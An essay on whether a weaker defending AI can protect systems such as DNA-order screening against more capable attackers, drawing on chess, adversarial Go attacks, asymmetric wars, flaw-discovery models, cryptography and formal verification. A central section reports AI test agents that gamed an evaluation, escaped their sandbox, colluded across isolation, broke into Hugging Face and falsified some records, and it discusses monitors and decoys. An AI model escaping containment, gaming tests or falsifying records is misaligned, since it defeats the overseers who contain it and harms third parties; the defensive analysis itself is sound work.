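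In March 2024, Navara beat the chess engine Leela 7–3 at knight odds, meaning that Leela started each game without one of its knights. Nine months later, Liang, who had almost the same rating as Navara, lost to Leela 9.5–4.5 at the same odds. The Leela Chess Zero project attributes the improvement to a network trained specially for odds games. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kolby Mcgowan, who generated training data for the project, says that a Leela network practises by playing a piece down against a network that plays like a human, sometimes for 400,000 games or more. An attacking AI could likewise practise against copies of a weaker but better-placed defender, and get better at beating it without becoming more capable in general.

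The program also improved a lot at larger odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the early queen-for-knight version at about 2250 on the Lichess scale for rapid games. By March 2026, the project considered 2800 fair for blitz. Rapid and blitz ratings are on different scales, so the gain isn't exactly 550 points. But a player who won reliably with that much extra material when the program first appeared could easily have been losing two years later.

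Extra thinking time can make up for weaker training in programs as well as in people. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), by Andy Jones, provides the main measurement. Jones trained many programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, on boards up to 9×9. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training could replace about a fifteenfold increase in the computing power used to look ahead during play. If that held more widely, a defender with a hundredth of its rival's training would need about 225 times as much computing power when making decisions to match it. Jones also found that a program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two-thirds of the games, as the ratio form predicts. But his programs all learned in the same way and played a small game with fixed rules, so the trade-off may be very different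 for finding software flaws.

### Weaker programs that beat stronger ones at Go

A weaker side sometimes wins without extra resources by exploiting a specific flaw in the stronger side. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to defeat KataGo, then one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although they did not play Go well. In the best-known attack, KataGo forms a ring of stones around one of its opponent's groups and wrongly treats the ring as safe until the opponent has surrounded and captured it. Human experts learned to carry out this attack without a computer's help, and it also worked against other superhuman Go programs that had not been used in the training.

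Wang and colleagues found that the flaw persisted even after KataGo had trained against their attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defenses: training the program on positions that people had constructed to show the flaw, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the design of its network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood new attackers trained against the repaired program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variants of the same ring trick.

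These results are encouraging for a weaker defender because they show that a generally superior system can still have a glaring weakness. However, the defender would find such a weakness harder to exploit than the researchers did. They could play as often as they liked against a copy of KataGo that never changed, while the defender is unlikely to have a copy of its rivals, which will keep changing anyway. The defender resembles KataGo more than its rivals do, because its design is fixed and it has been in its post for a long time. An attacker that obtained a copy of the defender could search for a flaw in private, and past repairs to Go programs suggest that fixing one flaw may leave others of the same kind.

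In odds chess, too, a fixed program can be the one at risk. The knight-odds version of Leela does not avoid standard opening moves, and *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes beating it with a line said to be 250 years old. A player who knows which openings a program will play can prepare one in advance. A defender can make this harder by varying its behavior, as long as all its possible responses are reasonably safe.

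### How often the weaker side wins wars

Weaker sides also win a substantial share of wars. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft analyzed 197 conflicts between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was much more powerful. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' summary, the weaker side won nearly a third of these conflicts, and won more often after 1950.

In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), Arreguín-Toft explains this by strategy. A direct approach aims at the enemy's ability to fight, usually by attacking or defending with regular forces. An indirect approach, such as guerrilla warfare, aims at its willingness to continue. He compares the weaker side's best choice to Muhammad Ali's victory over George Foreman in 1974, when Ali leaned on the ropes and let Foreman wear himself out. The French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduces the figures from his later book, which covers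 wars up to 2003:

| Strategies of the two sides | Stronger side won | Weaker side won | Number of wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same approach (both direct or both indirect) | 76.8% | 23.2% | 151 |
| Opposite approaches | 36.4% | 63.6% | 22 |

The second row rests on only 14 victories in 22 wars. If those wars were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 80%. But they weren't a random sample, because the sides chose their strategies. A movement with popular support and good hiding places is more likely both to choose guerrilla warfare and to win, so the strategy may explain only part of the success. Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* reports, however, that the pattern holds regardless of the type of government and weapons technology.

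These sides had fewer soldiers, less money and poorer weapons, but there is no reason to think they were less intelligent. Vietnamese commanders could understand American plans, anticipate mistakes and invent tactics. The defending AI lacks this ability but may have plenty of resources. If its attackers have fewer machines but plan better, they resemble the guerrillas more than the defender does.

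The reasons the guerrillas succeeded also apply poorly to the defender. A guerrilla army can scatter, hide and wait, but a system that screens DNA orders has to answer them every day from a known address. According to the French ministry's summary, the stronger side needs to win quickly because a long and costly war will probably make it withdraw. The states behind a ban could likewise lose patience if an attacker copied the guerrillas by avoiding direct confrontation and making enforcement expensive.

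### Gaps wider than anyone has measured

These cases cover a limited range of capability gaps. Both sides in every war were human, and even the largest chess handicaps involve players who understand the game and can usually see why they lost. A defending AI might face attackers whose plans it couldn't understand even afterwards. Extending the trend from a 1,000-point rating gap in chess to a gap like that would be a guess, whichever side it favored.

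In chess, skill cannot make up for a large enough disadvantage in pieces. A beginner who has learned to checkmate with a king and queen against a lone king will beat even a perfect player every time, because the rules fix which moves are possible. A defending AI would be this secure only where something equally firm limits what an attacker can do, such as a mathematical proof about a piece of code or the absence of any physical connection to a machine.

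## Whether a weaker defender can close its software flaws first

Few of the computers a defender depends on have limits that firm. Most run ordinary software, which contains mistakes that can let an intruder read passwords or take over accounts. The defender can fix a mistake only once somebody has found it. If an attacker finds it first, the attacker has a *zero day*, a flaw unknown to the defender. Both sides therefore search the same code, and a less capable defender might still find the flaws first if it started earlier or could run more searches.

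### Searching for the same flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe have a simple model of this search. The software contains N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them until none are left. The attacker puts in A units and the defender puts in D. The number of zero days the attacker can expect is

zero days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part, min(N, A), is the number of flaws the attacker finds. The rest is the fraction of all flaws the defender has missed. Multiplying the two is correct if the sides search independently, because the defender then misses the same fraction of the flaws the attacker finds as of the other flaws.

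Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides make the same effort. If each finds 20, the attacker expects 20 × 80/100 = 16 zero days. If each finds 50, the attacker expects 25. The number falls back to 16 when each finds 80, and to zero when each finds all 100. At first, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so more effort by both usually gives the attacker more zero days. Later, the defender has found so many flaws that few of the attacker's finds are still secret. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *OD-scaling*, because growth in both sides' effort favors offense first and then defense. *Defensive saturation*, the level of effort at which the defender finds every flaw, is 100 units here.

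The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders gain little by finding and fixing flaws, because an attacker is unlikely to have found the same ones. The model gives the same result when the search is small, since a defender that finds 2 of the 100 flaws cuts the attacker's zero days by only 2%. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the most sophisticated study of rediscovery available in 2019 supported Rescorla but did not settle the question. Even if he is right about searches that find a small fraction of the flaws, he could be wrong about AI tools that find most of them.

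Both sides' AI tools might also find the same flaws more often than chance would predict, which would help the defender. If both sides found the same 50 flaws, the attacker would have no zero days instead of 25. This overlap would help a weaker defender less, because an attacker with better tools would presumably find those 50 and some others.

In this model, even a slow defender eventually eliminates all zero days. Suppose the attacker finds five flaws a day and the defender finds one. After 20 days the attacker has found all 100 and the defender has found 20, which leaves 80 zero days. That number then falls by one a day, reaching zero on day 100. If the defender had started 50 days earlier, the peak would have been 30 instead of 80, and a 100-day head start would have prevented any zero days. This effect of a head start is the strongest reason for a defender to begin while it has no capable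 rivals.

However, if the attacker needs only one flaw, the defender gains very little until its search is almost complete. If each side has found 99 of the 100 flaws, there is a 99% chance that the attacker has found the one the defender missed.

### Flaws the defender cannot recognize

So far, the weaker defender has only been slower. It may also be unable to recognize some flaws at all, such as one that appears only when several harmless-looking functions run in an unusual order. We can represent this by limiting the defender's finds to a ceiling, K:

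zero days = min(N, A) × (N − min(K, D)) / N

This is an extension of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model and not one of their results. Suppose the defender can only ever find 80 of the 100 flaws:

| Effort by each side | Zero days if the defender can find every flaw | Zero days if it can find only 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 16 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80 | 16 | 16 |
| 90 | 9 | 18 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 |

An attacker that can find all 100 flaws keeps 20 zero days however hard the defender works. Beyond 80 units, more effort by both sides starts to help the attacker, because only the attacker is still finding flaws. More computers or a longer head start would help the defender only if they allowed it to recognize kinds of flaws it had been missing.

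Nobody has measured such a ceiling for a real pair of AI systems. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, raises the closely related question of whether more powerful AI systems find every flaw that weaker ones find, or whether weaker ones sometimes find flaws that stronger ones miss, as happens with human researchers. A weaker defender is better off in the first case. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, of which the defender can find and fix 80 and the attacker can find 90. If the attacker's 90 include all of the defender's 80, the attacker is left with 10 zero days. If the two sides find flaws independently, the attacker is left with 90 × 20/100 = 18 on average, because the defender spends some of its work fixing flaws that the attacker would never have found.

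The defender doesn't have to find every flaw itself. Garfinkel and Dafoe count everyone with an interest in fixing a flaw as part of the defending side. For example, a much stronger AI at another company may find a flaw in a common operating system, and a defender that runs that system then receives the fix. Withers suggests that developers could release a powerful new tool in stages, giving it first to the people who maintain the most important software. The ceiling would then depend on the best system that anyone was willing to use for defense.

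This help doesn't cover software that only the defender uses. The program that decides which DNA orders to approve might be one of a kind, so outside companies would have little reason to search it for flaws. The defender's makers could pay for an outside search, but the searchers would learn about the flaws before they were fixed, which would make a rival's owners a poor choice for the job.

### Whether the flaws ever run out

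Both versions of the formula assume a fixed number of flaws, but Withers doubts that defenders can rely on this. He describes most modern software as "dense" with vulnerabilities and says that finding them all is impractical at present and may be computationally infeasible for complex enough programs. He thinks better tools will keep finding more. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Georgetown University researcher Lohn (2025) is more open to the possibility that defenders using AI on a large scale will find and fix most flaws, leaving even superhuman attackers with little to use. Lohn also points out that defenders can design some systems to have fewer flaws, and can even prove some of them secure.

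Neither of them has a count that would settle the disagreement. It would help to measure how quickly the computing power needed to find each new flaw rises as a search continues. If each further flaw in a program takes ten times as much computing power to find as the last, a defender could soon make the next one take more than most attackers would use. If the amount hardly rises, the attacker will always find another. Withers recommends that researchers measure this increase for the hardest flaws.

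Developers also add new flaws when they change the code. Garfinkel and Dafoe say defenders would have a decisive advantage if they could find large majorities of the flaws faster than new ones appeared. If developers add five flaws a month and the defender finds and fixes 10% of the open ones each month, the number of open flaws settles at 50, because 10% of 50 is five. A defender that fixes half of them each month gets the number down to 10, but never to zero. Lohn expects that AI could also speed up the writing of software, which would give attackers more code to search.

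A defender with one narrow job can avoid much of this by changing its software as little as possible, since it doesn't need new features to attract customers. It should still install security fixes, though each fix is also a change.

Even a complete list of flaws wouldn't protect software if nobody fixed them. In 2007, the nonprofit MITRE Corporation named 13 "unforgivable" types of vulnerability that were well known and easy to detect. Withers notes that most of them remain on MITRE's list of persistent weaknesses. They persist more because of poor effort and incentives than because of a lack of intelligence, so a less capable but diligent defender could do better than many companies do now.

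### What the defender gains from running the network

Lohn lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer networks and nine that defenders do, but he doesn't add them up to decide which side is ahead. Several of the defender's advantages come from controlling the network under attack, so they may hold even when the attacker is more capable.

Before an attacker arrives, the defender can choose which machines can communicate, what software they run and who has permission to do what. A less capable AI could also prepare a stricter network arrangement for emergencies. Lohn points out that prepared changes take effect just as quickly whether a human or an AI orders them. An AI that improvises could respond to a wider range of attacks, but an attacker might trick it into making harmful changes.

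The defender can record almost everything that happens on its machines. It usually has too many machines to watch them all closely, but AI systems can examine more of the records than people can. An attacker can partly offset this advantage by studying the network for long enough. Rob Joyce, when he led the hacking team at the US National Security Agency, said that his team put in the time to know a network better than the people who designed and protected it. Attackers can also disguise their activity in ways that fool an AI. Lohn writes that more complex AI systems have historically been harder to secure against such tricks, so a simpler defender may have an advantage here.

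The defender can also run large AI models next to the data and search a gigabyte of software for flaws without worrying that anyone will notice. An intruder doing the same must either use the victim's computers or send the data elsewhere, and both might reveal its presence. The intruder may therefore have to use a smaller model. This could narrow the gap in capability inside the network, but it doesn't help with flaws in public code, which the attacker can study on its own computers.

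An intruder usually has to get past several protections in turn, and Lohn notes that the defender can slow some of these steps. For example, the defender could hold any large file transfer until a person approves it. He adds that a single flaw is sometimes enough, especially in services that give outsiders direct access to important systems. A screening service that accepts orders from the public is one such service.

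Finally, the defender can plan for a successful attack. It can keep offline backups and maintain ways to work by hand. It can also limit what any computer can do, as states do by keeping their nuclear weapons off the open internet. Lohn calls this *resilience* and describes the people in an organization as one form of it, since an intruder can't control them directly. Replacing them with AI systems would remove that protection, and the remaining staff might forget how to do the work.

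### The cost of checking and patching everything

Withers agrees that AI has helped defenders more than attackers so far, but he lists several reasons why this might change. One is that the best AI tools are expensive to run. Suppose a thorough search of one program costs $1,000. A defender with 10,000 programs would have to spend $10 million to search them all, which is 1,000 times what an attacker would spend if it chose to search only ten of them.

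The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, according to Withers, but developers still charge high prices for their newest models. A defender might therefore be able to afford only last year's AI across its whole network, while its attackers can afford this year's AI in a few places. Even an organization with access to the best models could have weaker AI than its attackers on most of its network.

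The formula leaves out the time it takes to fix a flaw once it is found. If the defender finds two flaws a week and needs four weeks to fix each one, it has eight known but unfixed flaws at any moment. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Withers wrote in 2025 that this usually took them days or weeks, and he expects AI to make it faster. Defenders would then have to install fixes almost immediately.

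But a hurried fix can do more damage than the flaw. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. If suppliers can't ship DNA without approval from the system that enforces a ban, a crash of that system delays research but leaves the ban in place. If they may ship when the system is unavailable, an attacker can get around the ban by crashing the system, without having to take it over.

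Mistakes also do more harm to the defender than to the attacker. An attacking AI that fails 99 times can try again if no one traces the attempts, but a defending AI that often blocks legitimate work will lose the support of the people it works for. Attackers can provoke such mistakes. Withers warns that they could manipulate an AI that cuts off suspicious machines into locking out the defender's own staff.

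### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

Many of these advantages and burdens were present in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, but no one had told them to attack another company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible.

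The test, called ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Some of its tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

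There were two defenders. OpenAI had to keep the agents in, and Hugging Face had to keep them out.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the defenders did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another and reached the internet | A team at OpenAI noticed some of this late in the month |
| July 4–8 | Overloaded an OpenAI server, then regained internet access through it | OpenAI repaired the server and resumed the tests |
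| July 10–12 | Found exposed Hugging Face credentials, then took over many of its machines | Hugging Face had not yet stopped the spread |
| July 13–16 | Turned back to OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had detected and removed an intruder |
| July 19–20 | Gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it began stopping the tests |

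OpenAI had tested the isolated environment beforehand, but the agents could install software through an internal server that was connected to the internet. They combined several previously unknown flaws to reach the internet through that server. OpenAI, the defender here, did not foresee this route, although the server was an obvious place to look.

The leaders who handled the server failure in July did not know about the agents' messages, an earlier warning that another team had seen in May. They treated the failure as a security incident, blocked the route they knew about and rebuilt the server. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents were back on the internet the same day. Between May 26 and July 13, the agents found at least four ways to misuse this one server, including two that gave them administrator powers. Closing the known routes did not remove every flaw in this case, though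 four flaws don't show that there will always be more to find.

### How Hugging Face found and traced the intruders

Hugging Face runs programs that automatically process uploaded datasets. The agents uploaded a dataset that made these programs run the agents' commands. The agents then collected passwords and keys and moved through several groups of machines over a weekend. They got in through zero-day flaws, which is the situation Garfinkel and Dafoe's model describes.

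AI helped to detect the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses language models to sort through its security records and separate signs of trouble from routine noise. The company detected the agents by connecting many signals that each looked minor. SANS, which trains security staff, also notes that the individual probes were too weak to trigger a closer look. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes a Hugging Face statement that describes the successful route as hidden among thousands of failed ones.

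The defender had this advantage because it ran the network, and using it did not obviously require an AI as capable as the attackers. A modest system can detect that one account has contacted 40 machines it never used before. But the failed attempts that hid the successful route also gave the defender more to detect, and a more capable attacker might need far fewer attempts and leave fewer signs.

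The response was slower than the attack. Hugging Face says the agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems. Afterwards, it changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed the response. An AI can work through a weekend, but a defender whose AI must wait for a person to act loses that time.

To find out what the intruders had done, Hugging Face had AI agents examine a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. Running it on the company's own computers also meant that the stolen passwords in the log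 were not sent to an outside provider.

The company used this model to reconstruct the order of events, identify which passwords the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It says the work took hours instead of the usual days. The later reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or nearly three a minute on average. SANS says the log was cluttered with the agents' monologues and with test code that looked like malicious software, so the work included deciding what to ignore.

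GLM-5.2 was Hugging Face's second choice, after models it considered better. This may be the most encouraging part of the case for a weaker defender, because a model that wasn't the best available could still work out what a large group of capable agents had done. But it was reading a record of finished actions and had time to check its conclusions, which is easier than predicting the agents' next move.

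The refusals also show that a defender can lose access to a capable model during an attack. A defending AI that calls on a stronger commercial model in an emergency depends on the provider's filters, and perhaps on its goodwill. Hugging Face advises others to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves.

### Monitoring and decoys

OpenAI often has automated monitors read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting, but it wasn't using them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may overstate how well the monitors would have done at the time, because OpenAI had improved them with knowledge of what to look for. A defender also can't normally read the reasoning of a rival's AI. Even in this case, Wijk and colleagues found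 that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the records they examined.

Decoys need no such access. A defender can place fake passwords, accounts and machines on its network that no legitimate user has any reason to touch. Anyone who tries one is almost certainly an intruder, so even a simple AI can recognize the alarm. SANS recommends using many decoys, because AI agents can't easily tell a fake from a real one. If there are nine fake passwords for each real one, an intruder who picks at random has a 90% chance of setting off an alarm on the first try.

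That calculation depends on the intruder being unable to tell decoys from the real thing. SANS bases this advice on experience, not an independent test, and it sells security training. A more capable attacker might notice that a fake account has no history, or use only passwords it has seen someone else use. Decoys also help only if someone acts on the alarm. At Hugging Face, they might have shortened the two and a half days, but they wouldn't have closed the flaws that let the agents in.

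### Recovery is easier to show than resistance

Hugging Face did not resist the attack in the sense that matters for a ban. The agents gained administrator access to several groups of machines and collected passwords from four regions. If those machines had been approving DNA orders, the attackers could probably have approved their own.

The damage was still small. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the tests. The defense may not deserve the credit, because the agents were looking for information about a test. Some refused to take part, and OpenAI says that some took destructive steps to stop others from moving private data. Attackers that wanted to end a ban might show less restraint.

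The recovery went better. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords. When OpenAI asked it on July 20 to cancel some of those passwords, Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face had also found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

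Still, it is unclear how much further attack this recovery had to withstand. Many of the agents stopped on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. Others turned to OpenAI's network from July 13, which is also the date of the last action that Hugging Face recovered. Hugging Face's repairs may have kept the agents out, or the agents may have stopped trying. OpenAI's first repair, which failed within a day, is a better test of recovery against an attacker that keeps going.

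SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker's speed and independence were new but its methods were not. If so, familiar precautions would have helped a great deal, such as isolating any machine that runs outsiders' code and giving each password as few permissions as possible. A less capable defender can do both. But in September 2025, Withers described an AI that could carry out a whole cyberattack as speculative, and one did so less than a year later. A defender that plans around what attackers can do today may not have long to prepare for the next improvement.

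Recovery is enough only if the defender can undo the harm, as it can by replacing a stolen password. It can't undo the theft of a recipe for a pathogen. For DNA orders, the defender could gain time to recover by having suppliers wait a week after each approval, then recheck it against records kept off the network. An intruder that stayed for two and a half days would be gone before its forged orders shipped, but one that went unnoticed for a month would receive them unless the second check caught the forgery.

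## Protections that do not depend on being the more capable side

A defender can't take back a pathogen recipe once someone has stolen it, so it needs some protections that work the first time and keep working as attackers improve. Some attacks might fail no matter how capable the attacker is, either because they take more computation than anyone has or because a mathematical theorem proves they can't succeed.

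### Keys that nobody can guess

Suppose the defender marks each DNA order it approves with a code that only someone with its secret key can compute. The key is 128 random bits (zeros and ones), so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible keys. An attacker that tries 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about 10¹³ years to try them all, almost 800 times the age of the universe.

Insight doesn't help with this kind of search, because every key is equally likely, but speed does. If the attacker's speed doubled every 4 months, the rate assumed earlier for an attacker's effectiveness, the attacker would finish in about 15 years. By then it would have to be about 20 trillion times as fast as when it started. But the defender can switch to a 256-bit key, which takes 2¹²⁸ times as many guesses, with very little extra computation. Just counting to 2²⁵⁶ on a conventional computer would use more energy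 than the Sun will give off in its lifetime, even at the theoretical minimum for each step. A large quantum computer would need only about the square root of the usual number of guesses, so a 256-bit key would then be about as safe as a 128-bit key is now. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum computer can do better by guessing and checking alone.

For some purposes, the defender does not have to assume any limit on the attacker's computing power. It could give a supplier a printed list of random 20-digit numbers, one for each future order, and approve an order by sending the matching number. The attacker can test a guess only by submitting it. With a million guesses, its chance of forging a particular approval is one in 100 trillion, however intelligent it is. However, somebody has to deliver and guard the list, and a thief who copies it can forge the approval for any order it covers.

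A short, reused key is more convenient, but its security is less certain. The figure of 10¹³ years assumes that trying every key is the best attack, which nobody has proved for a practical cipher. A general proof that such ciphers are hard to break would also settle the P versus NP question, by showing that some problems with easily checked answers have no efficient solution. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still described that question as open in December 2026.

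### How a shortcut broke SIKE

*Public-key* cryptography lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, hard to reverse. SIKE was a public-key method that its designers hoped would resist quantum computers. The idea behind it dates from 2011, and the US standards institute NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its search for new standards on 5 July 2022 (Castryck and Decru, 2023, *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*). Castryck and Decru broke SIKE before the end of that month.

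Before Castryck and Decru's attack, the best general attack known needed about 2¹⁰⁸ steps against SIKEp434, the version with the lowest security level NIST would accept. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, that would take about 10 million years. Castryck and Decru's program took about an hour on a single processor core. Larger keys hardly helped, because although the most secure version should have been 2⁷⁹ times as hard to break by the old estimate, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) put the time to break it at about 20 hours.

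The attack on SIKE used a theorem from the 1990s that no one had seen applied to it, and a more capable attacker is more likely to see such connections. David Jao, one of SIKE's inventors, accepted the result within days. In *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, Jao (2022) mentioned a change that might block the attack, but added that "attacks always get better, never worse". A defender that relied on SIKE would not have been warned by a gradual decline in its security.

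### AI systems that look for shortcuts

People found the attack on SIKE, but in July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described attacks that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found mostly on its own. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that had survived two years of expert review. According to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026), two researchers had already shown that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would allow a faster attack, but they hadn't found a symmetry that worked, and Mythos did. The project took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, and the person overseeing it was not a specialist in the field. HAWK's developers then withdrew it from NIST's process, according to Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm*.

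Mythos also improved attacks on weakened versions of established ciphers. The standard cipher AES scrambles data in ten rounds when the key has 128 bits, and researchers often study versions with fewer rounds.

| Target | Work needed before | Work needed now |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small version for testing attacks | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ (under 4 hours on a 96-core server) |
| HAWK-512, meant for real use | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
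| HAWK-1024, meant for real use | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 200 to 800 times the new figure | About 2⁸⁹ |
| LEA, a cipher for small devices, 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁸⁶ | Under an hour on a desktop computer |

None of these attacks threatens a system in use. The AES attack also requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing.

In Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green expects ciphers like AES, where sender and receiver share the same key, to survive better than public-key methods. Designers make such ciphers deliberately messy, which leaves little structure to exploit. Public-key methods need neat structure, and Green thinks too few people have studied even the older ones to rule out a good attack. This favors a defender with a fixed set of suppliers, because it can deliver keys to them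 by hand and avoid public-key methods.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two new NIST standards already in use. At the sizes people use, the attack is far slower than existing ones. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions, but the group expects improvements to the attack soon. Anthropic calls the result a "limited signal" that weaknesses could turn up in future, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

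An assumption can also fail without any practical effect. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every possibility on any input a computer could store. The refutation would overturn hundreds of theoretical results, but it would not help an attacker find a cryptographic key.

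CIRG recommends combining methods that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break all of them. If each of two methods has a 10% chance of failing within ten years, the chance that both fail is 1% if the failures are independent. If half of each method's risk comes from an advance that would break both, that chance rises to about 5%. CIRG also wants systems that can replace a broken method quickly. But an attacker might use the replacement procedure to switch the defender to a weak method, so the procedure needs as much protection as the keys.

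A cryptographic scheme can fail even if the problem it relies on remains hard. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) reports that AI agents found failures in eight published constructions, all in the constructions themselves rather than in the assumptions beneath them. In one, a value that was supposed to commit its author to a single message could be opened as any message. Software that implements a sound scheme can also contain mistakes.

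### How a weak system can check a strong one's work

*Formal verification* aims to rule out such mistakes by proving that a program does what its designers intend. It involves four steps:

1. People write a *specification*, an exact statement of what the program must always or never do.
2. They describe in mathematical terms what each instruction in the program does.
3. A person or an AI writes a proof that the program, so described, meets the specification.
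4. A small program called a *proof checker* confirms that each line of the proof follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule.

Suppose a program may approve at most five sensitive orders a day. It keeps a count that starts at zero, approves an order only if the count is below five, and then adds one. Because the count rises by one only when it is four or less, it never exceeds five, no matter how many requests an attacker sends or how cleverly it chooses them.

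Testing can't give this assurance, because failing to find an attack doesn't show that none exists. Eurasia Review describes a similar difficulty in a routing problem. In 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a short route through 24,978 places in Sweden, and anyone with the data could check its length. Proving that no shorter route existed took another 14 months and the equivalent of about 85 years of computing time on one computer.

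Checking a proof takes far less ability than finding one. A weak defender can therefore ask a much stronger AI for a proof about the defender's software and run the checker itself. It doesn't need to trust the proof's author, because the checker should reject a false step no matter who wrote it. The defender still has to trust the checker, and a hostile author might look for a bug in it. Running several checkers reduces this risk. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that one of Anthropic's mathematical proofs passed three checkers that different teams had built independently.

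The specification is harder to check than the proof. In the example, the count resets every midnight, so an attacker that can change the program's clock can get five more approvals whenever it likes, and the proof will still hold. A proof supplied by a rival might therefore be correct but establish a property that doesn't protect the defender.

The best-known verified program is seL4, a *microkernel*, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009, a team in Australia completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. On a computer running seL4, an attacker that takes over the program reading incoming orders can still be unable to reach the program that holds the key. The developers state what they take for granted:

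- The processor and memory work as described.
- The startup code and a few hundred lines of low-level machine code are correct.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are trusted or kept from doing so.

The original proof also assumed that the compiler, which turns C code into machine instructions, was correct, but later work removed this assumption for some processors. The proofs don't rule out leaks through timing, where an observer learns a secret from how long an operation takes.

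Hardware sometimes violates these assumptions. In 2014, researchers showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip could change bits in neighbouring rows. A proof about the code remains valid, but it no longer guarantees what the machine will do.

### What AI has done to the cost of proofs

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, or roughly half a working day for each line of code. Few organizations could devote that much labor to larger programs. AI systems now write difficult proofs much faster, at least in mathematics. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports OpenAI's claim that its model found its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October 2026 and checked it the next day in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* reports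 that in November an AI research system completed a proof of a conjecture about the limits of quantum computing on its third day of work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reports that the Lean community has verified the AI-assisted proof.

A machine-checked proof can save a defender a lot of checking. Mythos found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A defender that had to check every claim that way would soon fall behind.

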